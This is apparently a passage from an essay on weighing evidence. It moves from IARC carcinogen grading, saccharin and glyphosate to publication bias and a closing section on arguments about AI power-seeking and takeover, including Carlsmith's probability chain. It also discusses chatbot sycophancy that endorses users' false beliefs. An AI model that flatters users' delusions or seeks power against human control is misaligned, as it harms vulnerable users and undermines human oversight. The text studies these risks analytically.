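A working group of experts without conflicts of interest meets for about eight days. Subgroups first grade three streams separately:

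- **Human evidence** is *sufficient* if studies show an association and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is *limited* if a causal interpretation is credible but the group can't rule those out, and *inadequate* if the studies are too poor or inconsistent, or don't exist.
- **Animal evidence** is usually sufficient if the substance causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.
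- **Mechanistic evidence** is strong, limited or inadequate, depending largely on whether different kinds of experiment agree.

The whole group then combines the grades by a published table, simplified here.

| Human | Animal | Mechanistic | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1: carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | 2A: probably carcinogenic |
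| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that it belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B: possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, or weaker | 2B |
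| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 3: not classifiable |
| All other combinations | | | 3 |

Combining these streams makes sense because they mostly fail for different reasons. If a farmer misremembers which weedkiller he used, that error can bias a study of farmers but not an experiment on rats. But experiments on rats and on rat cells would both mislead if rats differ from people in the relevant way. IARC partly guards against this by normally requiring some evidence from people or human cells for class 2A.

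"Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning in this scheme, and a working group may depart from the table if it explains why. Since 1971, IARC has placed 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B, according to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*. Sufficient human evidence puts an agent in Group 1 even if no mechanism is known, contrary to a strict reading of the Russo-Williamson thesis.

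### Key characteristics of carcinogens

IARC once used mechanistic evidence mainly to adjust a classification that human and animal studies had already suggested. *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making* describes how the 2019 rules gave mechanistic evidence a more equal role. The change built on a 2012 workshop where experts looked for properties that established human carcinogens share and identified ten "key characteristics". For example, a carcinogen may damage DNA, interfere with DNA repair, cause chronic inflammation, suppress the immune system or make cells divide indefinitely.

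A working group searches for evidence on each characteristic, which makes it less likely to consider only a favoured theory of how the chemical works. But a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how common each characteristic is among harmless chemicals, and the list, which comes from known carcinogens, doesn't show this. IARC acknowledges this problem for oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells that harmless chemicals can also cause. Working groups therefore treat it cautiously unless they also find other characteristics.

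Strong mechanistic evidence can raise an agent's classification. In 1994 IARC put ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, in Group 1 although the evidence from human cancer studies was limited. The National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022), a workshop report, cites this decision as an example of the value of mechanistic studies. Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification, but this is rarer. Vincent Cogliano and colleagues counted 52 agents that IARC had raised on mechanistic grounds by 2008 and eight that it had lowered.

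### Saccharin

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. In 1981 the US government added saccharin to its list of substances "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people.

The rat evidence was consistent. IARC's *Saccharin and its salts* (1999) reports four experiments in which sodium saccharin, fed to two generations, caused bladder tumours in males. Researchers eventually found that high doses cause a precipitate containing calcium phosphate to form in rat urine. The precipitate damages the bladder lining, cells multiply to repair it, and some of this growth turns into tumours.

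Two findings suggested that the urine's composition was the cause, not saccharin itself. The acid form of saccharin puts about as much saccharin into the urine as sodium saccharin does but doesn't have this effect, while high doses of other sodium salts produce the same precipitate. Human urine differs from rat urine in ways that IARC considered critical.

The doses were also far higher than human intake. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Agents, Substances, Mixtures, or Exposure Circumstances Delisted from Report on Carcinogens*, the bladder damage occurred when sodium saccharin made up at least 3% of the diet. A rat eats roughly 5% of its body weight a day, so a 3% diet would give it about 1,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily. Average human intake is generally below 1 milligram per kilogram.

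In 1999, IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 because the mechanism that caused tumours in rats did not apply to people. It still graded the animal evidence for sodium saccharin as sufficient and the human evidence as inadequate. The rat experiments shared a bias that repeating them in other laboratories would not have revealed.

Not everyone accepted the new evidence immediately. Before the delisting, a board of outside advisers voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the US list, according to Down To Earth's *Fatal flavour*. The National Toxicology Program removed it in 2000 but said it could not rule out a small risk to some groups, such as heavy users. That December, President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label, according to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* (2003). In Europe, a 1995 limit on daily intake based on the rat tumours stayed in place until 2024,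 when the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) raised it in its *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)*.

### Glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. That November, EFSA (2015) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two agencies disagreed about all three streams of evidence (human, animal and mechanistic).

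The two assessments drew on the same studies of farmers. Some case-control studies had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, but cohort data had not confirmed the link. IARC graded this evidence as limited. All but one of the experts from EU member states agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer. That does not contradict IARC's grade, because "limited" means that researchers have not established causation. Critics argued in an open letter that the data met the definition of limited evidence, and EFSA pointed out in its reply that the EU's criteria use IARC's definitions. The disagreement was therefore about how much weight to give each study, and the European reviewers relied more on the cohort data.

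IARC uses publicly available evidence, so it depended on published summaries of most of the industry's animal experiments. EFSA had the full reports and five additional experiments that its reviewers considered valid. IARC found significant increases in tumours in two rat studies and upward trends with dose in two mouse studies. EFSA's reviewers found no significant increase in any of nine rat studies. They dismissed the mouse trends because individual dose groups did not differ significantly from untreated mice, similar experiments did not show the same tumours, and very high doses may cause tumours by poisoning the animal generally.

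More experiments make it easier to judge whether a result is due to chance. If researchers test 20 types of tumour in each sex at the usual 5% level, they should expect about two false positives per experiment, or somewhat fewer if some tumours are very rare. EFSA was better placed to notice these false positives. But outside scientists could not read the full industry reports at the time, so they could not check EFSA's reasoning as easily as IARC's.

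IARC found strong mechanistic evidence that glyphosate damages DNA and causes oxidative stress. EFSA thought DNA damage unlikely, and attributed positive results for some commercial glyphosate weedkillers to their other ingredients. It said the distinction between glyphosate and these mixtures mainly explained why the two agencies reached different verdicts. That can't be the whole explanation, because IARC based its grade for the animal evidence on studies of pure glyphosate, and rated the evidence of DNA damage as strong for pure glyphosate as well as for the mixtures.

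EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic *hazard*, so it disagreed with IARC even before considering how much people are exposed to. This weakens the common explanation that the two bodies differ because IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk, although BfR, Germany's federal risk-assessment institute, does describe the European verdict in terms of risk from proper use. The distinction better explains a 2016 verdict by a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, which could not exclude cancer in mice at very high doses but thought a risk to people from their diet unlikely.

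IARC's table shows how much each disagreement matters. Under the 2019 rules, lowering only the animal grade or only the mechanistic grade would leave glyphosate in Group 2A. Lowering both would put it in Group 2B, and lowering the human grade to inadequate as well would put it in Group 3.

Later human studies did not end the dispute. In 2018 a cohort study of more than 54,000 US pesticide applicators found no overall association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis pooled that study with earlier ones, using the most heavily exposed group in each where possible, and found a 41% higher risk among exposed people than among those with little or no exposure.

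### A label without a method

The epidemiologist Douglas Weed reviewed 92 papers that used the phrase "weight of evidence" and reported in 2005 that it often did not refer to a specific method. Some authors used it to mean a collection of studies, or a way of judging them that they did not describe. Weed recommended that anyone using the phrase explain their method in full. The British health department also used the phrase "balance of evidence" about influenza without explaining its method.

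Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach*, acknowledge that the methods behind EFSA's own informal judgements were "mostly not spelled out". Under their guidance, assessors assemble the evidence into lines of similar type, weigh it, and integrate it into an answer. When weighing, they consider *reliability* (how close the information is to the truth), *relevance* (how much it would contribute to the answer if it were fully reliable) and *consistency* (whether different pieces are compatible). The saccharin experiments on rats, for example, were quite reliable but turned out to have little relevance to people.

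EFSA's guidance doesn't prescribe a method for any of these steps, and the options range from expert judgement to statistical models. Assessors must record what evidence they used, what they excluded and where they relied on judgement. Two EFSA panels could therefore follow the guidance and still reach different verdicts. IARC leaves less freedom at the last step, but its experts still have to decide whether a body of studies counts as limited or inadequate. Unlike IARC, EFSA asks assessors to give their conclusion as a range of possible answers, with a probability for each if they can estimate it.

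The main argument for explicit rules is that they let people trace a disagreement to particular grades, as with glyphosate, even if they can't resolve it. At the National Academies workshop, the epidemiologist Neil Pearce said that regulatory committees under pressure need a "paper trail". But he opposed scoring individual studies and discarding those with low scores, partly because case-control studies always score lower than cohort studies. Formal rules may also make little difference to the answer. At the same workshop, Hanna Boogaard described a review of 350 studies of traffic pollution in which a rule-based rating and a narrative judgement mostly gave the same levels of confidence.

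### Joiner, Milward and joint evidence

American judges face a similar problem when they decide whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion that a chemical caused a disease. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer at 37 and blamed PCBs, industrial chemicals found in electrical transformer fluid. His experts cited mouse experiments and four studies of people exposed at work.

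In General Electric v. Joiner, the trial judge found each piece of the experts' evidence on PCBs and lung cancer inadequate. The mice were infants injected with massive doses, and they developed a different type of tumour. In one human study the researchers had declined to blame PCBs, and in another the increase in lung cancer was not statistically significant. A third study did not mention PCBs, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to other carcinogens. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision to exclude the experts, holding that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between data and conclusion. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, replied that weighing all the evidence together is not inherently unscientific. IARC later placed PCBs in Group 1 because they cause melanoma, which supports the view that PCBs can cause cancer but not the experts' claim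 about lung cancer.

A federal appeals court was more receptive to joint evidence in Milward v. Acuity (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with products containing benzene, had a leukaemia so rare that large human studies were hard to carry out. The toxicologist Martyn Smith, who later led the paper that set out the ten key characteristics, argued from several kinds of evidence, including benzene's established link to a broader group of leukaemias and the type of chromosome damage it causes. The trial judge excluded his opinion because no single line of evidence was good enough. The appeals court held that a conclusion drawn from all of them together could still be reliable. Smith's evidence concerned whether benzene can cause this leukaemia (general causation), but Milward also had to prove that it had caused his own (individual causation). He lost in 2016 because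 the courts excluded the expert who was to testify on individual causation.

The philosopher Susan Haack defended judging evidence in combination in *Proving Causation* (2008). She compares evidence to a crossword, in which an answer gains support from its clue and from the entries that cross it. Evidence of a mechanism can make it more likely that an association in a human study is causal. In the earlier worked example, four independent reports of harm together raised a probability of 10% to 64%, although one alone raised it only to 18%. A judge who tested each report separately against the "more likely than not" standard of American civil cases would wrongly reject all four.

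But a 10% chance of a shared bias cut that 64% to 30%. Haack accepts that whether joint evidence is stronger depends partly on how well the pieces fit together and how secure each one is. In 1986 an appeals court in Washington considered studies of Bendectin, the American name for Debendox, the drug that William McBride wrongly blamed for birth defects. The expert in the case had conceded that no single study proved that the drug caused them. The court compared the studies to pieces of a mosaic that showed little when viewed separately.

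### An illustrative grade for AI psychosis

IARC has never assessed chatbots and did not write its rules for them. Applying those rules to the triggering claim is only an illustration, but it shows which missing evidence matters most.

| Stream | Evidence on chatbots | Illustrative grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Case reports, patient records and a reader survey | Inadequate, because none compares heavy users with similar light users |
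| Animal | None | Inadequate |
| Mechanistic | Replies to psychotic statements, flattery experiments and simulations | Limited, because none measures psychosis |

These grades lead to Group 3, "not classifiable". IARC stresses that Group 3 is not a finding of safety and often means that important research is missing. A cohort study that found more psychosis among heavy users, but could not rule out that early illness had led them to chatbots, would raise the human grade to limited and the class to 2B. Some readers might think the existing records already justify those ratings. Adding strong mechanistic evidence would raise the class to 2A.

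Hardy and colleagues distinguish *standalone* lines of evidence, each of which can answer the question, from *complementary* lines, which answer it only together. The mechanistic grade is hard to improve because the evidence for the proposed mechanism is complementary. The mechanism has three links: chatbots endorse false beliefs, endorsement makes users more confident, and greater confidence can develop into psychosis. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the first link, 90% sure of the second given the first, and 30% sure of the third given the other two. The probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%. Further studies of how chatbots reply could raise it to 27% at most, because they would only make the reader surer of the first link.

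The most obvious difference between chemicals and chatbots is in how dose can be measured. A toxicologist can measure milligrams per kilogram, but hours of use are a poor measure of chatbot exposure, because ten hours of debugging code and ten hours of discussing a simulated universe are not equal doses. The user also influences the exposure. Ms A asked for "magical realism energy", and a person who is becoming ill may draw stranger replies from the same model. Chat logs record the exposure word for word, but researchers have not agreed on what to count in them.

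**Changing products** make it unclear what a verdict would cover. Glyphosate is the same molecule in every study, yet scientists still disagreed about whether to assess it alone or in commercial mixtures. A company can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A verdict on chatbots in general would cover very different products, and one on a single version might be out of date before a working group could meet. A verdict on a property such as sycophancy would stay relevant for longer, but researchers would need to measure that property the same way across models.

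There is also no animal model, because animals can't discuss beliefs with a chatbot. Simulated users are the nearest substitute, but the mechanism that leads a language model to adopt a paranoid view may not exist in people, just as the precipitate that formed in the urine of rats given saccharin did not form in people who used it.

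## Publication bias and other selection effects

Written predictions don't help readers if a study with a disappointing result is never published. *Publication bias* is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking or positive results more often than null ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with *registered reports*, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

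Publication bias can make a positive result much weaker evidence. If a study has a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose 20 teams run such a study and only positive results are published. If there is no effect, at least one team will still get a positive result 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If the effect is real, at least one almost certainly will. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6 for a reader who knows only that a positive paper exists.

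### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose an agreeable chatbot raises people's confidence in a false belief by 0.1 standard deviations, and a team compares 50 people who used it with 50 who did not. The standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. To be significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39, away from zero. So even a careful team's estimate, if it is significant and in the expected direction, will be at least about four times the true effect.

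The team would get such a result only about 7% of the time, and those estimates would average 0.48. Another 0.7% of studies would be significant in the wrong direction, so about one in 11 significant results would suggest that the chatbot made people less confident. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme example by Gelman and Carlin, in which a study had a 6% chance of a significant result. Significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect, and 24% had the wrong sign.

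Estimates from larger studies are much less exaggerated. The live-chat experiment on flattery had about 400 people per version of the chatbot, so a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations would have been significant. The observed difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, far too large for this kind of exaggeration to explain.

Researchers can also select among their own analyses, for example by dropping participants or changing the statistical model until a result is significant. This is called *p-hacking*, and it doesn't always make the published record worse. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) shows that manipulations that change the result a lot always increase the bias. Small ones increase it when journals publish most null results, but reduce it when journals publish very few. In the example above, suppose a team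 nudges an unpublishable estimate of 0.37 up to 0.40. The new figure is still far too high, but it lowers the published average of 0.48. If a journal would have accepted 0.37, the nudge only adds error.

### Looking for the missing studies

A *funnel plot* shows each study's estimate against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the base is empty. But the effect may really be larger in small studies, for example because they use a more intense exposure than is practical in a large study.

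A *selection model* estimates how likely non-significant results were to be published compared with significant ones, along with the average effect and how much effects vary. The estimated average can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (Moss and De Bin, 2019) applied two models to experiments on "power posing", the idea that expansive postures have psychological benefits. The uncorrected average was 0.48 standard deviations. A model of publication bias reduced it to −0.06, and a model of p-hacking reduced it to 0.18. With one extreme result left out, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.16 and 0.18.

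In simulations reported in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) found that tests for publication bias often missed it even with 1,000 studies, if true effects varied and the data didn't fit the model's assumptions. A test that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Schimmack recommends estimating the possible amount of bias instead, but the confidence intervals from common selection models contained the true amount only about half the time. A method Schimmack helped develop did better.

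With *preregistration*, researchers publicly record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. Readers can then notice if the analysis changed or the study was never published. This helps with new studies but can't remove the bias from older ones.

Funnel plots, selection models and preregistration don't work on case reports. A funnel plot needs an estimate and a standard error from each study, and a case report has neither. Selection models need a range of results, including some unremarkable ones, but psychiatrists don't write up patients who talked to a chatbot every night for a month and stayed well. A case report can't be preregistered because the patient has already arrived. A clinic could, however, announce that it will ask every new patient about chatbots for a year and publish the totals whatever they are. This would be a survey, and it would include the uneventful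 cases.

### Violent video games and aggression

Researchers have used most of these tools in the long dispute over whether violent video games make people aggressive. In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues combined experiments, surveys and studies that followed players over time. For experiments on aggressive behaviour, they reported a correlation (*r*) of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They found little sign of publication bias using *trim-and-fill*, which fills the gap in a funnel plot with mirror images of the studies on the other side. In 2015 the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression, but not to violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force* reports that many scholars objected to language implying the evidence was conclusive.

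Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, reanalysed Anderson's data with more methods and found substantial publication bias in the experiments. They put the effect on behaviour at 0.15 at most and possibly as low as 0.02. The experiments that Anderson's team had labelled "best practice" showed more signs of bias than the rest, perhaps because the selection had favoured significant results. One correction for bias gave an effect of 0.08. An experiment would need about 960 people to detect that reliably, but four in five of the best-practice experiments on behaviour had fewer than 140.

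Replying in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, Kepes, Bushman and Anderson accepted that selective publishing had distorted the evidence, but argued that it had exaggerated the effects only modestly. The two teams used different corrections, and the data could not show which was right.

Studies that follow young people over time provide a partly separate test. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 samples totalling about 21,000 young people. Their tests found no publication bias, although with so few samples they could easily have missed it. In an earlier analysis, Prescott and colleagues found a slightly larger effect and called it meaningful.

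| Analysis | Type of study | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Experiments on behaviour | 0.21 |
| Hilgard and colleagues | The same, corrected for bias | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Prescott and colleagues | Following players over time | 0.078 |
| Drummond and colleagues | Following players over time | 0.059 |
| Drummond and colleagues | Those with more good practices, such as standard measures | 0.012 |

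Much of the remaining dispute is over whether such a small effect matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* reports that Mathur and VanderWeele found considerable agreement among the rival analyses on a consistent but small harmful effect. Christopher Ferguson, one of Drummond's co-authors, argued in Scientific American that an effect of 0.08 is essentially meaningless because it would explain less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Drummond and colleagues treated anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link. One reviewer of their paper wanted a threshold of about 0.04, and another wanted about 0.2.

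Preregistration didn't end the argument either. In 2019 Przybylski and Weinstein published a registered report, *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed their public data with different measures and found a link. The original measures may have been poor, but the critics chose theirs after the data were available, which preregistration is meant to prevent.

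### How citation builds authority

Selection continues after publication, when authors decide which papers to cite. Drummond and colleagues found an average effect of 0.114 in papers that cited no research contradicting their hypothesis, and 0.032 in papers that cited some. Authors who expect harm may choose analyses that are more likely to show it, and readers who rely on their literature reviews will not learn of the contrary evidence.

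Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced every citation in a network of 242 papers for the claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. Of the 214 citations to the main experimental papers, 94% went to four influential papers with supporting data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other 6% went to six papers with data that weakened or refuted the claim, although the same laboratory had written two of those six.

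Greenberg also counted citation paths, such as a new paper citing a review that cites an experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supporting paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Reviews contain no new data, yet four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

Some later papers misreported the findings they cited. One experiment found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and only a few muscle fibres containing it in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. In another case, authors had suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited them when stating as fact that the deposits come first.

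In a simulated network where every supportive paper also cited the critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. The claim therefore looked strong in large part because authors hadn't cited the evidence against it, though Greenberg's analysis doesn't show that the claim was false.

### Tracing the cases behind four papers

Papers on AI psychosis have begun to form a similar network. The table shows the people behind four of them, including the two chat-log studies described earlier.

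| Paper | Main contribution | People it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Formal model | Eugene Torres, Allan Brooks, other press cases and the Human Line Project's total |
| Dohnány and colleagues | Theory and simulated conversations | Torres, the Windsor Castle intruder, a boy whose mother sued over his suicide, a Reddit thread, and patients of two of the researchers |
| Moore and colleagues | Analysis of chat logs | 19 users, some already known from the press |
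| Mehta, Moore and colleagues | Statistical model of chat logs | 19 users, probably mostly or entirely the same |

Chandra and colleagues cite the *New York Times* for Torres's case and *Bloomberg Businessweek* for the Human Line Project's total of almost 300 cases. Brooks, whom they use as a separate example, works for the project, so he is probably also included in that total. Chandra and colleagues also cite Dohnány and colleagues for the idea of a feedback loop, and that paper cites the same *Times* story. A reader who follows the references can therefore reach the same case, Torres's, by two paths.

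His story has also become more definite as others have retold it. Like eWeek, Chandra and colleagues write that Torres had no history of mental illness, and leave out the qualifications in the *Times*.

Both papers reasonably use these cases to introduce a problem that they then study by other means. Counting each paper as further evidence that chatbots make people delusional would be a mistake. The four papers draw on one or two overlapping groups of log contributors, a handful of people known from the press or the courts, and an unstated number of patients. The patients may be the most independent evidence in the two theoretical papers, but Dohnány and colleagues give no details that would let readers assess that evidence.

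The safest way to count is to list people instead of papers and record how each person was first identified. Drummond and colleagues similarly took only one study from each dataset, because some datasets had produced several articles. On a list of people, Ms A and each of the Danish and Vanderbilt patients would appear once, with a hospital as the source, however many reviews cite them.

### Selection that hides harm

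Other kinds of selection make chatbots look safer than they are. Clinicians who don't ask about chatbot use will miss cases, so Dohnány and colleagues want routine assessments to include questions about it. Users may also play down a harm. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that they wanted to confirm no effect. Habitual players appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers expected harm, and in that group the link between games and aggression disappeared. People who are fond of a chatbot might play down its harms in the same way.

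Companies have the best data and a reason to hold back bad news. Suppose a company has run a sound study of whether its chatbot causes delusions, and would publish a reassuring result 90% of the time but an alarming one only 30% of the time. If it publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio in favor of harm is 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7. But outsiders seldom know whether such a study exists. If the chance that the company ran one is only 10%, the ratio falls to 0.97 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.07. Silence is therefore informative mainly when a company has registered a study in advance.

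Dohnány and colleagues suggest that companies share key safety data with regulators and researchers. They also propose a central platform for reporting harms, modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for drugs. Such a platform would find cases that clinicians miss, but publicity would inflate its totals, so it would also need the companies' usage figures.

### When the direction is unknown

Selection in both directions doesn't cancel out. Suppose a source would, without selection, report harm with probability 0.8 if harm is real and 0.2 if it is not. The table shows how two kinds of selection change its likelihood ratios. In the second row, selection has a two-thirds chance of producing a report of harm whatever the truth. In the third, it has a one-third chance of doing that and a one-third chance of hiding any harm.

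| Selection | Ratio for a report of harm | Ratio for a report of no harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.25 |
| Only towards harm | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Direction unknown | 1.5 | 0.67 |

If selection can only exaggerate harm, a report of no harm is as strong as it would be without selection, as in the earlier publicity example. If we don't know whether selection exaggerates or understates harm, both kinds of report lose most of their value as evidence. In that second case, a reader who starts with a 10% probability of harm would raise it to 14% after a report of harm, compared with 31% without selection.

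When the direction of a bias is unknown, the range around an estimated rate should be widened on both sides, and the estimate should not be automatically lowered. The Danish records gave a rate of 0.07% for potential harm. If the raters' standard was so low that only a third of those cases were real, the rate would be about 0.02%. If the raters were right but staff had recorded only one harmful case in ten, it would be 0.7%. Searching another ten million notes would not narrow that range, but a hospital could start to narrow it by asking several hundred consecutive patients about chatbots and comparing their answers with the staff's notes.

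## Many weak arguments in the debate over losing control of AI

People who worry that advanced AI could act against human intentions on a large scale can't study those systems directly because they don't exist yet, so they have to argue from theory, comparisons and the behaviour of today's models. Since at least 2013, they have disagreed about whether a collection of weak arguments can justify confidence.

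### Sinick's case for many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, used to look for one relatively strong argument for or against spending money to reduce risks from AI. Any such argument depended on several inputs, including what kind of AI people would build by default, and his view swung whenever new evidence changed one of them. He noticed that some people's opinions held up better than his. They collected many independent weak arguments and took the side these favoured overall. In 2013 he recommended doing the same.

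Sinick's example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's later earnings. He gave six arguments for it, including that such graduates earn more, that well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills, and that the claim is conventional wisdom. He also gave counterarguments to each. If each argument independently has a 50% chance of failing, all six fail only about 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). Sinick settled on about 90% confidence because some counterarguments overlapped. The arguments overlap too, since the conventional wisdom probably comes from people noticing that these graduates earn more.

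Sinick later wrote that four to eight independent weak arguments are enough for confidence in a subtle judgement. If the arguments are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, four would raise a probability of 10% to 64%, and eight would raise it to 97%. With the 10% chance of a shared bias from the earlier example, eight would raise it to only 22%.

Readers objected that people can easily invent weak arguments for whichever side they favour. Suppose a determined advocate could always find six plausible arguments for a true claim, and could find six for a false one 80% of the time. A list of six would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. People also hear mostly from their own side, so they might do better to compare the best argument from each side than to count arguments. Arguments for the same conclusion also often share a method, a source or an unstated assumption.

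Sinick replied that people should list weak arguments on both sides, and should ask their opponents for more when the stakes are high. He added that he would have expected readers to argue against his claim about earnings if it were false, and nobody had. The lack of replies is some evidence for his claim, but only if people who disagree are reading and think a reply is worth their time. He accepted that hidden dependence between arguments is a serious weakness, and gave the example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues approve and talented people are joining, when a bubble explains all three. He recommended using both styles of argument together.

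The opening post of a later online discussion, *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, suggests that people tend to average the arguments they hear instead of adding them up, so a weak argument can make a case less persuasive. This is a practical problem for anyone arguing about AI risk. The participants mostly relied on personal experience, but averaging can be reasonable, because a bad argument gives listeners a reason to doubt the advocate's judgement about the good ones.

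### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky drew a related distinction in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). *Sequence thinking* means making a best guess at each question in a single model of the world and accepting whatever conclusion follows. *Cluster thinking* means considering a decision from several perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain one can count, a limit Karnofsky calls "sandboxing".

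Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker might multiply a tiny chance of success by a vast number of future lives, apply several large discounts and still choose the space charity. A cluster thinker would treat that calculation as one argument for the space charity, and weigh it against the vaccination charity's better organisation and the better record of charities like it.

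Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had used ten propositions, each 50–80% likely, to argue for paying to have one's body frozen after death. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is 11%. If one were really 1 in 100,000 and the other nine stayed at 80%, that chance would fall to about 1 in 750,000.

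Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but he prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for discovering new ideas, because sequence thinking exposes assumptions and allows surprising conclusions. A cluster thinker would demand unusually solid support for the claim that machines could take control from people, since it is far from ordinary experience. This caution helps avoid many false alarms, but it would also make people slower to recognize a danger with no precedent. Cluster thinking also doesn't remove bias shared by its sources, because expert opinion and conventional wisdom can both come from the same few arguments.

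### Chains and routes

The best-known chain in this debate is Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An *existential catastrophe* is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
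| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small errors in the same direction could produce a change of that size. Raising all six probabilities by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives an overall estimate of 13%, and lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6%. General optimism or pessimism could easily affect all six.

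A chain of probabilities can make a danger look too small if readers forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done enormous damage, people are struggling to control them, so the next step is more likely than it seems today. Dividing an argument into more steps also tends to lower the final probability, because few people assign any step a probability near 100%. A chain also covers only one way for things to go wrong, as Carlsmith acknowledges. But a chain can make a danger look too large if it omits a necessary step.

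Arguments that offer several routes to disaster have the opposite structure, since only one route has to work. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 23% chance that at least one leads to disaster. But suppose all five require AI systems to pursue goals consistently over long periods. If that has a 10% chance of happening, and each route then has an independent 50% chance, each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to just under 10%. People can also raise the total just by imagining more routes, if they give every vivid new story a few per cent.

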